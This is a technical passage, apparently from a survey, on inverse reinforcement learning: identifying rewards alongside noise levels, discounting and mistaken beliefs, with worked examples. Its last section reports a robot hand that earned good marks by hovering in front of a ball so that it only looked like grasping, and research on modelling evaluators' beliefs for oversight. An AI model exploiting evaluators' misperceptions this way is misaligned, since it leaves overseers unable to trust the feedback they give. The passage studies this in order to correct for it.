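Armstrong agrees that excluding any particular reward function is easy. It takes only about one bit of information to say that people have preferences and that they are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But he thinks that many other wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and that an observer who excludes them one by one will end up writing the right one by hand.

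The commenter proposed scoring each pair by how well it predicts what people do and what they avoid doing, with extra points if the reward function alone predicts their actions. These two criteria penalise reversed goals, but they also give the greedy pair a perfect score because $R_\pi$ predicts every action. The observer would therefore need at least one more criterion to discover that people make mistakes.

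Armstrong and Mindermann could not say how many criteria would be enough, but they see many possible assumptions between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming only that the explanation is simple. They call Shah and colleagues' method a promising first try. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

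## Estimating noise and time discounting together with goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof relies on implausible planners, such as one that takes the red bus whatever the person wants. An observer can exclude these by assuming a form for the planner with only a few unknown parameters. For example, she can assume Boltzmann rationality with a positive inverse temperature $\beta$, which also excludes the negated planner. She then tries to learn $\beta$ and the person's discount rate along with the reward function.

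### Noise and the size of rewards

An observer of the choice between A and B couldn't separate $\beta$ from the size of the rewards, and watching plans with many steps doesn't help. If every reward is $c$ times as large, the Bellman equation makes every $Q$ value $c$ times as large, so dividing $\beta$ by $c$ leaves $\beta Q$ the same. The smoothed maximum behaves in the same way:

$$\frac{c}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{(\beta/c)\,cQ(s,a)} = c\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

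None of this depends on the transition probabilities, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help either.

The simplest solution is to fix the scale by convention, such as by setting the best outcome to be worth 1 more than the worst. This is harmless for one person, but an observer who applies it to two people assumes that they have the same amount at stake, and will therefore attribute every difference in consistency to skill.

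A person often reveals the same goals in several ways, for example by driving a car and by saying which of two routes she prefers. Suppose two options differ in reward by $\Delta$, and she picks the better one 73% of the time when driving and 95% of the time when asked. The log odds are 1 and 2.9, so $\beta_{\text{drive}}\Delta = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{ask}}\Delta = 2.9$. The observer learns that her answers are 2.9 times as reliable as her driving, which tells him how much weight to give each. He still can't work out $\Delta$, because doubling it and halving both $\beta$s would fit her choices equally well.

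The same reasoning applies to several people who share a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) estimates how expert each demonstrator is while learning a reward function from all of them. If Ann picks A over B 73% of the time and Bob does so 88% of the time, a shared reward function implies that Bob is twice as reliable as Ann. Without that assumption, Bob might instead prefer A to B twice as strongly. A shared reward function is plausible for people demonstrating an assigned task, but much less so for people going about their own lives.

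To learn $\beta$, the observer needs choices for which he already knows the rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, get these by telling a person to pursue a made-up reward function. They record what she does and pick the $\beta$ that makes her actions most likely. They then use this $\beta$ to infer a reward function they don't know.

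### What a wrong noise level costs

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people in grid worlds, where the reward for each square depended on its colour and the observer considered 1,000 possible reward functions. The people gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, where the person decides when to halt a robot. The observer fitted $\beta$ to five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown one from five pieces of feedback.

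When the feedback was very noisy, fitting $\beta$ led to much lower regret than assuming $\beta = 1$, and did about as well as knowing the true value. Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it, because it makes the observer too confident. For example, suppose the observer thinks A is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than B, and the person picks A once. The observer becomes 52% sure that A is better if he assumes $\beta = 0.1$, but 99.995% sure if he assumes $\beta = 10$. A person whose $\beta$ is really 0.1 picks the worse option almost half the time, so an observer who assumes $\beta = 10$ will often be almost certain of the wrong answer.

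Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best one by $\delta$, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\delta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed value of $\beta$. For $\delta = 2$, this bound is about 14% at $\hat\beta = 1$ and about 0.005% at $\hat\beta = 5$. An observer who assumes the higher value can therefore almost rule out the person's true reward function after one such mistake.

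They also argue that underestimating $\beta$ is safe when the person never errs, because her true reward function is then a best-fitting one at any $\hat\beta$, but this isn't true in general. If A is 1 better than B, a perfect planner picks A, but a reward function under which A is 5 better makes that choice more probable than the true one does at every positive $\hat\beta$. The simulations and the danger of overconfidence are still good reasons to guess low.

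The researchers then gave their simulated people systematic biases that no value of $\beta$ describes. Fitting $\beta$ still helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, and it often did much worse than modelling the exact bias. One result shows that a good fit can be misleading. For people with a discount factor of 0.1, Boltzmann rationality matched behaviour closely and the fitted $\beta$ hardly varied across reward functions, yet the observer still did worse than one who knew the bias. Nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted such people equally well.

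A wrong $\beta$ also leads a robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Demonstrations give the most information when people are reliable, because each one is a choice among many possible paths. When people are erratic, most of those paths are noise, and a well-chosen comparison between two paths gives more information.

Ghosal and colleagues checked these findings on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, the researchers fitted $\beta$ using data from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for. The sample was small, and the researchers assigned the goals, so people may be more or less careful when pursuing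 their own.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead fit $\beta$ to ordinary behaviour by averaging over possible reward functions. But since they can only infer the product of $\beta$ and the size of the rewards from that behaviour, their estimate of $\beta$ would depend on how large they expected the rewards to be.

### A hundred dollars today

Someone prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, but she prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days. When the 30th day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the \$100.

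*Exponential* discounting, which uses a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, can't explain this. Her first choice requires $100 > 110\gamma$, but her second requires $100\gamma^{30} < 110\gamma^{31}$, which simplifies to $100 < 110\gamma$. *Hyperbolic* discounting, as in the procrastination example, can explain both choices. Its general form divides a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, and the procrastinator had $k = 1$. With $k = 0.2$, \$110 tomorrow is worth $110/1.2 \approx 92$ to her, less than \$100 today. But \$100 in 30 days is worth $100/7 \approx 14.3$ and \$110 in 31 days is worth $110/7.2 \approx 15.3$, so she prefers to wait. Any $k$ above 0.1 fits both choices.

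But she might not discount at all. Suppose she dislikes waiting for money once she has asked for it, and getting it the same day is worth an extra \$15 to her. Then she values \$100 today at \$115. Next month's choice involves no same-day money, so she takes the larger amount. Any same-day bonus above \$10 is consistent with her choices.

These explanations call for different help. If she is a hyperbolic discounter, a machine that pursues her undiscounted rewards would make her wait for the \$110. If she enjoys getting money at once, it would give her the \$100. More choices can separate the two:

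| Offer | Hyperbolic, $k = 0.2$ | Patient, with a \$15 same-day bonus |
|---|---|---|
| \$100 today or \$110 tomorrow | \$100 | \$100 |
| \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31 days | \$110 | \$110 |
| \$100 tomorrow or \$110 in two days | \$100 | \$110 |
| \$1,000 today or \$1,100 tomorrow | \$1,000 | \$1,100 |

If she takes the smaller amount in the last two rows, the observer can rule out the same-day bonus, but not every patient planner. A patient person whose reward for receiving \$100 after $d$ days is $100/(1 + 0.2d)$ would make all the same choices as the hyperbolic discounter. The offers are informative about discounting only if the observer has already ruled out reward functions that depend arbitrarily on how soon the money arrives.

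### Planning around a change of mind

A discount function doesn't fully specify a planner, because people differ in whether they expect to change their minds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile from home:

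$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1.$$

At the gym, the effort is immediate, and exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better.

A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this. She buys the membership, intending to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner predicts that she would skip the exercise and doesn't buy the membership. A *resolute* planner sticks to her first plan and exercises. The three behave identically under exponential discounting, since it is the only kind under which preferences never reverse merely because time has passed.

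The naive planner's wasted money is useful evidence for an observer. The sophisticated planner stays at home, but so would someone who gets little from exercise, so the observer can't tell these two apart from their behavior. To distinguish them, the observer could offer a free contract that forces the person to exercise if she buys the membership, which the sophisticated planner would sign.

### Inferring temptation

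Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that considers such planners. Each simulated person values an action by

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $d$ is the delay between now and the moment of acting. She picks her present action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta EU_0(s,a)}$. The two types differ in how they predict the next action $a'$. A naive planner assumes that she will choose it by $EU_{d+1}$, as if she kept today's point of view. A sophisticated planner correctly assumes that she will choose it by $EU_0$, because by then it will be the present.

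The learner doesn't know the rewards, $k$, $\beta$, the person's type or what she believes about the world. It starts with every combination equally likely within fixed limits and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r, k, \beta, \text{type}, \text{beliefs} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid r, k, \beta, \text{type}, \text{beliefs})\,P(r, k, \beta, \text{type}, \text{beliefs}).$$

In practice, Evans and colleagues divide each quantity into a grid of values and calculate the probability of every combination.

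Their example is set in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. The learner infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, which makes sense for a sophisticated planner who knows she would give in.

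The learner can therefore infer that a person prefers the option she chose less often. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's detour. The learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

Three walks do not reveal a simulated stranger's true preferences, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips suggesting that she liked the café. These judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other judges, who were not given this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned ordinary preferences and mistaken beliefs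 more often than temptation. The learner ranked the same three explanations highest.

The most direct comparison between the learner and people is the least convincing. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the learner's 59%. With only 50 people, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the 54% is consistent with an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, while the 59% is the learner's degree of confidence.

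Even perfect agreement would show only that the learner shares people's assumptions about temptation. Sharing them may be the right aim if they are the best guide available, but Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

### Can choices reveal the discount factor?

Evans and colleagues' learner always produces probabilities, whether or not more data would narrow them to a single answer. Economists have studied when more data would do this, mostly for exponential discounting.

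Without further assumptions, observed choices never identify the discount factor. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that for every discount factor below 1, some reward function reproduces the choices exactly. The student who takes the red bus 73% of the time may get a reward of 2 for each day at the library and have a discount factor of 0.5, or get a reward of 1.25 and have a discount factor of 0.8. Economists therefore usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

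Many studies instead look for something that changes a person's future without changing her present. For example, some Americans with drug insurance paid 25% of the cost of their medicines until their spending for the year reached \$2,510, and then paid the full cost up to \$5,726. Below \$2,510, a prescription costs the patient the same whether she has spent \$500 or \$2,400. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after crossing that threshold, so one who buys less as she approaches it must care about the higher prices ahead.

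Economists had often assumed that such a comparison determines the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that it may leave several. They set the reward of one anchor action $a_0$ to 0 in every state, and suppose that another action $a$ has the same reward in states $s_1$ and $s_2$. With $\beta = 1$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s_1)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s_2)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s_2)} = \gamma\,\Delta\,(I - \gamma T_0)^{-1} m.$$

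Here $T_0$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the anchor action, $m$ lists $-\log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$ for each state, and $\Delta$ measures how differently the choice between $a$ and $a_0$ affects the next state in $s_1$ and in $s_2$. The observer knows everything in this equation except $\gamma$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 only fixes the unit of reward.

The right-hand side can rise and then fall as $\gamma$ grows, so it can match the left-hand side more than once. In an example with three states, $\gamma = 0.34$ and $\gamma = 0.95$ both fit the data. A person with $\gamma = 0.34$ gives a reward five steps away less than 1% of its full weight, while a person with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives it 77%. They can respond identically because the impatient person gives little weight to a large difference in her future, while the patient person gives a lot of weight to a small difference.

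Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from special cases, only a finite number of discount factors below any given limit less than 1 satisfy the equation. If taking the anchor action once erases the effect of the earlier choice, the equation is linear in $\gamma$ and has one solution. This covers problems like deciding when to replace a machine, because a new machine is the same however worn the old one was. If the effect takes $n$ steps to disappear, at most $n$ discount factors satisfy the equation.

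These results need two assumptions that choices alone can't establish. The first is the anchor, although *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that an assumption about the shape of the rewards, such as that more of a good is always better, can sometimes replace it. The second is the form of the noise. Abbring and Daljord report Norets and Tang's result that if the noise may follow almost any distribution, every discount factor again fits the choices.

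A deadline also lets researchers compare different futures. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, Liu and Lin (2026) consider a firm that can repair a machine and has a contract that will eventually end. The immediate cost and benefit of a repair stay the same from year to year, so any change in how often the firm repairs a machine in a given condition must come from its view of the future.

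With two possible conditions, good and worn, the observer needs three dates. Let $z_1$ be the change in the log odds of repair between dates 1 and 2, and $z_2$ the change between dates 2 and 3. Whatever happens after date 3 affects $z_1$ through one more year of discounting than $z_2$, which gives

$$z_1 = \gamma\,\big[d\,(h_2 - h_3) + \rho\, z_2\big].$$

The number $d$ is the effect of a repair on the chance that the machine is worn next year, and $\rho$ is the effect of being worn now on that chance if the firm does nothing. At each date $t$, $h_t$ is $-\log$ of the probability of not repairing a worn machine minus the same quantity for a good one. In Liu and Lin's example, $z_1 = -0.106$, $z_2 = -0.305$, $h_2 - h_3 = -0.102$, $d = -0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The bracket equals −0.132, so $\gamma = 0.80$. The observer doesn't need to know what the machine is worth after the last date.

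Every discount factor fits if there are only two dates or if the firm's choices don't change over time. Even when only one discount factor fits, finding it can take a huge amount of data. In one of Liu and Lin's more informative simulations, with seven dates and a true discount factor of 0.8, the typical error was 0.055 even with a million separate histories.

### Several people with different horizons

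Cao and colleagues showed that observing a patient person and an impatient person with the same goals can reveal their reward function, provided the observer knows both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the discount factors are unknown. Its motivating example is hospital teams that all want patients to recover but differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators.

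An observer can test any guess at the discount factors by checking whether the linear equations for the shared reward function have a solution. With $n$ people, there are $n|A||S|$ equations and $(n+1)|S|$ unknowns, so the number of equations grows faster than the number of unknowns as people are added. Yao and colleagues tried discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With two people in a small test problem, every pair they tried had a reward function that fitted, and about 40% of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks. With three people, only the true discount factors fitted, and the same was true in two larger problems.

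Three people won't always be enough. In the two-bus example, suppose the observer knows that only days at the library matter. Each student's log odds of taking the red bus equal her discount factor times the reward for a day there. Every new student adds one equation and one unknown discount factor, so the observer can rank the students by patience but can't determine any student's discount factor. Adding people worked for Yao and colleagues because actions in their problems had consequences several steps later, and discount factors change the weights of those consequences in different proportions.

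Their results also rely on exact policies. With limited data, the observer has to accept reward functions that fit only approximately, so more combinations of discount factors remain possible. One of their algorithms, designed for perfect planners, put the discount factors in the right order but didn't recover their true values. The reward functions it learned still transferred well to new tasks.

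### Is the reward function enough to choose for her?

Hyperbolic discounting makes the problem harder. Economists often approximate it by *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which discounts exponentially and also multiplies all future rewards by one extra factor for present bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated planners who discount this way. They find that comparisons like the one with drug prices usually identify both the exponential discount factor and the present-bias factor, but are a poor way to estimate them because they barely capture the preference reversals that distinguish present bias.

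Skalse and Abate consider an observer who already knows a person's discount function, her noise level and whether she is naive or sophisticated. Her behaviour still determines her reward function only up to a modified form of potential shaping. The observer can therefore predict what she will do in the same environment, but can't work out what she should do if she discounted differently, which a machine would need to know to protect her from temptation.

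The gym shows how this happens. Here are two reward functions for a naive planner with $k = 1$ and $\beta = 1$:

| | Wants the benefits | Likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Buying, compared with going home | $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ | 1 |
| Exercising, compared with going home | $-16 + 15 = -1$ | −1 |

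Under both reward functions, she buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. A machine that weighs all her rewards equally would make her exercise under the first reward function, for a total reward of 13, but would let her buy the membership and go home under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$. The only exception is when $\gamma$ equals the weight that the person gives to a reward one step away. In the gym example that weight is 1/2, and a machine that used it as $\gamma$ would send her home, as her own impulse does.

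The theorem allows any reward function, but a little knowledge about rewards can let an observer infer much more. Suppose the observer knows that a membership costs her 1 and is worth nothing to her unless she uses it. If she is naive, she must have planned to exercise when she bought it. The benefits came later in that plan than the effort, so she gave them less weight, and they still outweighed the effort. Without discounting, the benefits outweigh the effort by even more, so the observer can conclude, without knowing $k$ or $\beta$, that exercising is better for her.

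The remaining weakness is the word "naive", because someone who discounts exponentially might also buy a membership and never use it if she thought the gym was next to her office and then found out it was across town.

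## Estimating mistaken beliefs together with goals

Someone who buys a gym membership because she thinks the gym is next to her office may be planning perfectly well, but with a mistaken world model. An observer who doesn't know what she believes can badly misjudge what she wants, even if he knows everything else about how she plans.

Suppose a hiker can take a path along a cliff, which is worth 10 to her if she doesn't fall, or a safe path, which is worth 8. If she thinks she will fall with probability $p$, and a fall would reduce the cliff path's value by $L$, the cliff path is worth $10 - pL$ to her on average. A perfect planner takes it only if $pL$ is less than 2. So if she plans perfectly and takes it, an observer can conclude that $L$ is less than 20 if she thinks the chance of falling is 10%, but only that $L$ is less than 200 if she thinks the chance is 1%.

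An observer can infer the product $pL$ from noisy choices, but not $p$ and $L$ separately. If the hiker is a Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 1$ who takes the cliff path 73% of the time, then $2 - pL = 1$, so $pL = 1$. Her loss from a fall, $L$, is 10 if she thinks the chance of falling is 10%, and 100 if she thinks it is 1%. Suppose the real chance is 5%. If $L$ is 10, the cliff path is worth 9.5 to her, and a machine should let her take it. If $L$ is 100, the cliff path is worth 5, and the machine should send her along the safe path. The observer can't determine which value of $L$ is right by watching her take more walks.

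### More unknowns than observations

Rawat and Rust ask whether a policy determines the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that produced it. It generally doesn't, because it contains fewer free numbers than the observer has to infer. With two states and two actions, a policy has two free numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. Even if the observer already knows $\beta$, he must infer nine numbers from these two: four rewards, one discount factor and four free transition probabilities (one for each state and action, since the probabilities of the two next states sum to 1).

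In general, the number of unknowns is

$$1 + |S||A| + |S||A|(|S|-1) = 1 + |S|^2|A|,$$

while the policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers. With ten states and three actions, that makes 301 unknowns and 20 observations. Rawat and Rust print a slightly different formula, which gives 11 unknowns in the small example instead of nine, but the conclusion is the same.

Watching the person in a second environment helps an observer who knows her beliefs, but it can make the shortfall worse if the observer doesn't know them. In the small example, the second environment adds two observations but four new beliefs to estimate.

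Economists usually avoid estimating beliefs separately by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that the person's subjective probabilities match the real ones. The observer can then estimate these probabilities by counting what happens after each action, but still needs an anchor action or some other restriction to find the rewards and the discount factor.

This assumption would be wrong for the hiker. If 5% of people on the cliff path fall, the observer sets $p$ to 5% and concludes that she assigns a penalty of 20 to a fall. If she actually thinks the chance is 1%, her penalty is 100. The observer's machine would calculate the cliff path's value as 9 and let her take it, although it is worth only 5 to her.

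Rational expectations are most plausible for events that people see often. A commuter probably has a good idea of how often her bus is late. Rare events are harder to judge. If 1% of hikers fall, someone who watches 100 hikers has a 37% chance of seeing no falls.

### Fitting beliefs and rewards at the same time

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to learn three things from one record of behaviour: the person's rewards $R$, her beliefs $B$ about the transition probabilities, and the real transition probabilities $T$. Their method looks for the values that maximise

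$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_{R,B}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{R,B}$ is the policy of a maximum causal entropy planner with those rewards and beliefs. The algorithm solves for this policy, calculates how a small change in each unknown would affect the sum, moves every unknown a little in the direction that increases the sum, and repeats.

The person's beliefs appear only in the first term and the real probabilities only in the second. Unless the observer assumes some link between them, seeing what happens after each action gives him no information about what she expected. The first term alone has the same ambiguity as the hiker's choices.

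In their experiments, Herman and colleagues set the person's beliefs equal to the real probabilities, which is rational expectations again. This lets the observer learn about the world from the person's choices. Someone who knows the terrain avoids bad ground, so the record contains few examples of what happens there, but her avoidance is evidence that the ground is bad. They tested the method on a grid based on a satellite image. A simulated traveller moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, and her reward function had two unknown weights. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that estimated the transition probabilities first and then the rewards. Its estimates also worked better on a second map. But the traveller had no false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can discover them.

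*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes what happens when an algorithm fits rewards and beliefs without such a link. Each step raises the reward for the demonstrator's actions and also changes her supposed beliefs so that she expects those actions to lead to better states. The paper concludes that the observer has to constrain the rewards and beliefs, because otherwise he can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs.

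A similar trade-off appeared in a method for neuroscience. Researchers who record an animal's brain activity want to know what the animal believes at each moment, so they can look for signals that represent those beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) consider an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue about whether food is inside. The animal incurs a penalty for walking between the boxes and another for pressing a button that opens one. They assume that the animal plans almost optimally but may be wrong about how often food appears and disappears and how reliable the lights are.

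Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first calculates how likely the animal thought each box was to contain food at every moment, given the current estimate of the animal's costs and assumptions. The second adjusts that estimate to make the animal's actions more probable. Wu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 time steps from a simulated animal that overestimated how quickly food came and went. For example, food appeared in one box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal thought it was 0.2.

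The estimates of the animal's assumptions and the effort of its actions were close to the true values, but their errors partly cancelled. They overstated both the animal's optimism about finding food and the effort of pressing the button. An animal that expects more food but finds the button more tiresome opens the boxes about as often as the original animal. When the researchers simulated a second animal with the estimated values, it behaved much like the first.

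Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. That is plausible for their task because they fixed the value of food at 1, held the cost of each action constant, and assumed that the animal understood the structure of the task and that the experimenter saw every clue the animal saw. If rewards could differ in every state, more data might not remove the trade-off.

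### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer can avoid the trade-off by first watching the person pursue goals the observer already knows. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use several such tasks to learn what a person believes about the effects of her actions, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in new tasks. They assume that her beliefs stay the same throughout, so each task with a known goal adds observations without adding unknowns.

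Their algorithm fits a separate set of $Q$ values for each task $i$, along with one set of beliefs $\hat T$ that all the tasks share. It minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first term is small when the $Q$ values make the recorded actions probable. The second penalises $Q$ values that don't follow from the known rewards and the supposed beliefs. Here $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the difference between $Q_i(s,a)$ and the value that the smoothed Bellman equation gives under $\hat T$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.

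Watching a person do one task isn't enough to identify her beliefs. If the only task is to reach a particular square, the observer can explain whatever she does by supposing that she thinks every button takes her straight there. With several targets, the observer also has to find beliefs that explain why she presses different buttons to reach different squares.

Even with unlimited tasks, an observer may be unable to identify some of a student's beliefs, though this needn't affect the rewards he infers. Suppose one student thinks that the red bus takes her to the library 80% of the time and the blue bus 20% of the time, wherever she gets on. Another thinks that the red bus takes her there 90% of the time from the library and 70% from the beach, and that the blue bus does so 36% of the time from the library and 16% from the beach. If both are maximum causal entropy planners with a discount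 factor of 0.5, they make identical choices under every reward function that depends only on where they are and which bus they take. The observer can't tell which beliefs a student holds, but he would infer the same rewards under either set.

Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated person in a 49-square grid whose controls were scrambled, so the button she thought would move her left might move her down. The algorithm learned her beliefs more accurately when it was trained on her attempts to reach more targets. Standard IRL, which assumed she understood the controls, failed to learn her rewards. IRL recovered her rewards accurately when it used the learned beliefs instead. The researchers also tried a variant of Herman and colleagues' method that learned rewards and beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, a result Reddy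 and colleagues connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The researchers knew which of nine possible places was the landing site. The players crashed often. The algorithm searched for a version of the game's physics under which their play would have been closer to optimal, and found one in which the game ran more slowly. This fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity.

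A computer then used these estimated beliefs to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a button, it estimated where she expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would bring the spacecraft closest to there under the real physics. This didn't require information about where she wanted to land. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

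This shows that the help was useful, but not that players held the beliefs the computer assumed. The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly with assistance, which could help players who understand the physics but react slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought.

### A server who wants to win

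Outside a laboratory, researchers usually can't assign people goals, but they can sometimes find people whose goals are obvious. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen et al., 2024) studies whether professionals such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic serve to the receiver's left, right or body. If a server only wants to win the point, the value of serving left is his subjective probability of winning the point that way, so there are no rewards to infer.

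The server could still hold many different beliefs about his chances, which may depend on the score, on whether this is his first or second serve, and on where he aimed his last two first serves. These make 324 situations, with three serve directions in each, so Anderson and colleagues describe the probabilities with 32 parameters. Rawat and Rust explain that identifying the beliefs requires both the known reward and restrictions like these.

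Anderson and colleagues also calculated the best serve direction for each situation from the actual outcomes of the players' serves. This strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. The gains remained significant after they allowed for error in the estimated probabilities. They conclude that servers win less often than they could mainly because they misjudge the probabilities, not because they plan badly, since their choices are close to optimal given what they seem to believe.

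This conclusion depends on the assumed planner. Anderson and colleagues compared models in which the server tries to win the current serve, the point or the whole game, and the point model usually fitted best. If they assumed instead that he planned for the whole game, his choices implied that he was too pessimistic about his chances.

The evidence for false beliefs is also weaker than the gains suggest. In each of these models, the same 32 parameters have to explain both where a player serves and how his serves turn out. For Federer serving to Nadal, the model of a server trying to win the point explains both about as well as a model that fits his choices and results separately ($p = 0.57$). If one set of probabilities can explain both, the data don't clearly show that Federer has false beliefs.

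### What an evaluator thinks she saw

People who judge the behaviour of an AI system can also be wrong about what it did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave the hand good marks when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator thinks she saw. Her good marks would then count in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

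Lang and Forré describe each behaviour $x$ by a list of features $f(x)$, such as the degree to which a piece of code is valid or contains security vulnerabilities. The evaluator's goals are a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, so the behaviour's real value to her is the weighted sum $w \cdot f(x)$. But she scores it by the features she believes it has, $b(x)$, so her feedback is $w \cdot b(x)$. They assume that the observer knows $f$, $b$ and her exact scores, and ask when he can work out the real value of every behaviour.

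Two lists of weights fit the same feedback if their difference $v$ satisfies $v \cdot b(x) = 0$ for every behaviour $x$ the evaluator scored, where $b(x)$ lists the features she had in mind when she scored it. This ambiguity is harmless exactly when every such $v$ also satisfies $v \cdot f(x) = 0$ for every behaviour the system could produce, where $f(x)$ lists the behaviour's actual features. If the observer knows nothing about the weights in advance, this holds exactly when each possible $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of the lists $b(x)$ for the behaviours she scored.

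In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores blocks of code. The table lists the features she thinks each block has.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose validity is worth 5 to her and a vulnerability is worth −8. Block D contains a vulnerability, but she misses it, so she gives D a score of 5. If she scores only A to D, an observer who assumes that she notices everything will work out from A and C that validity is worth 5, and will conclude from D that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. An observer who knows that she missed this one will realise that her scores contain no information about whether she hates vulnerabilities or loves them.

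Adding block E, where she does spot the vulnerability, solves the problem. She scores E at −3, 8 less than D, so the observer learns that a vulnerability is worth −8 to her. He can then correct her score for D to −3. This works only because the observer knows she missed the vulnerability in D.

Nobody has an exact description of what evaluators believe, so Lang and Forré weaken this requirement. The observer can replace the true model of the evaluator's beliefs with a broader one that *covers* it, meaning that the broader model can reproduce every combination of real values and feedback that the true model allows. If the broader model has no ambiguity, any weights in it that fit the feedback give the right values. However, a broader model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

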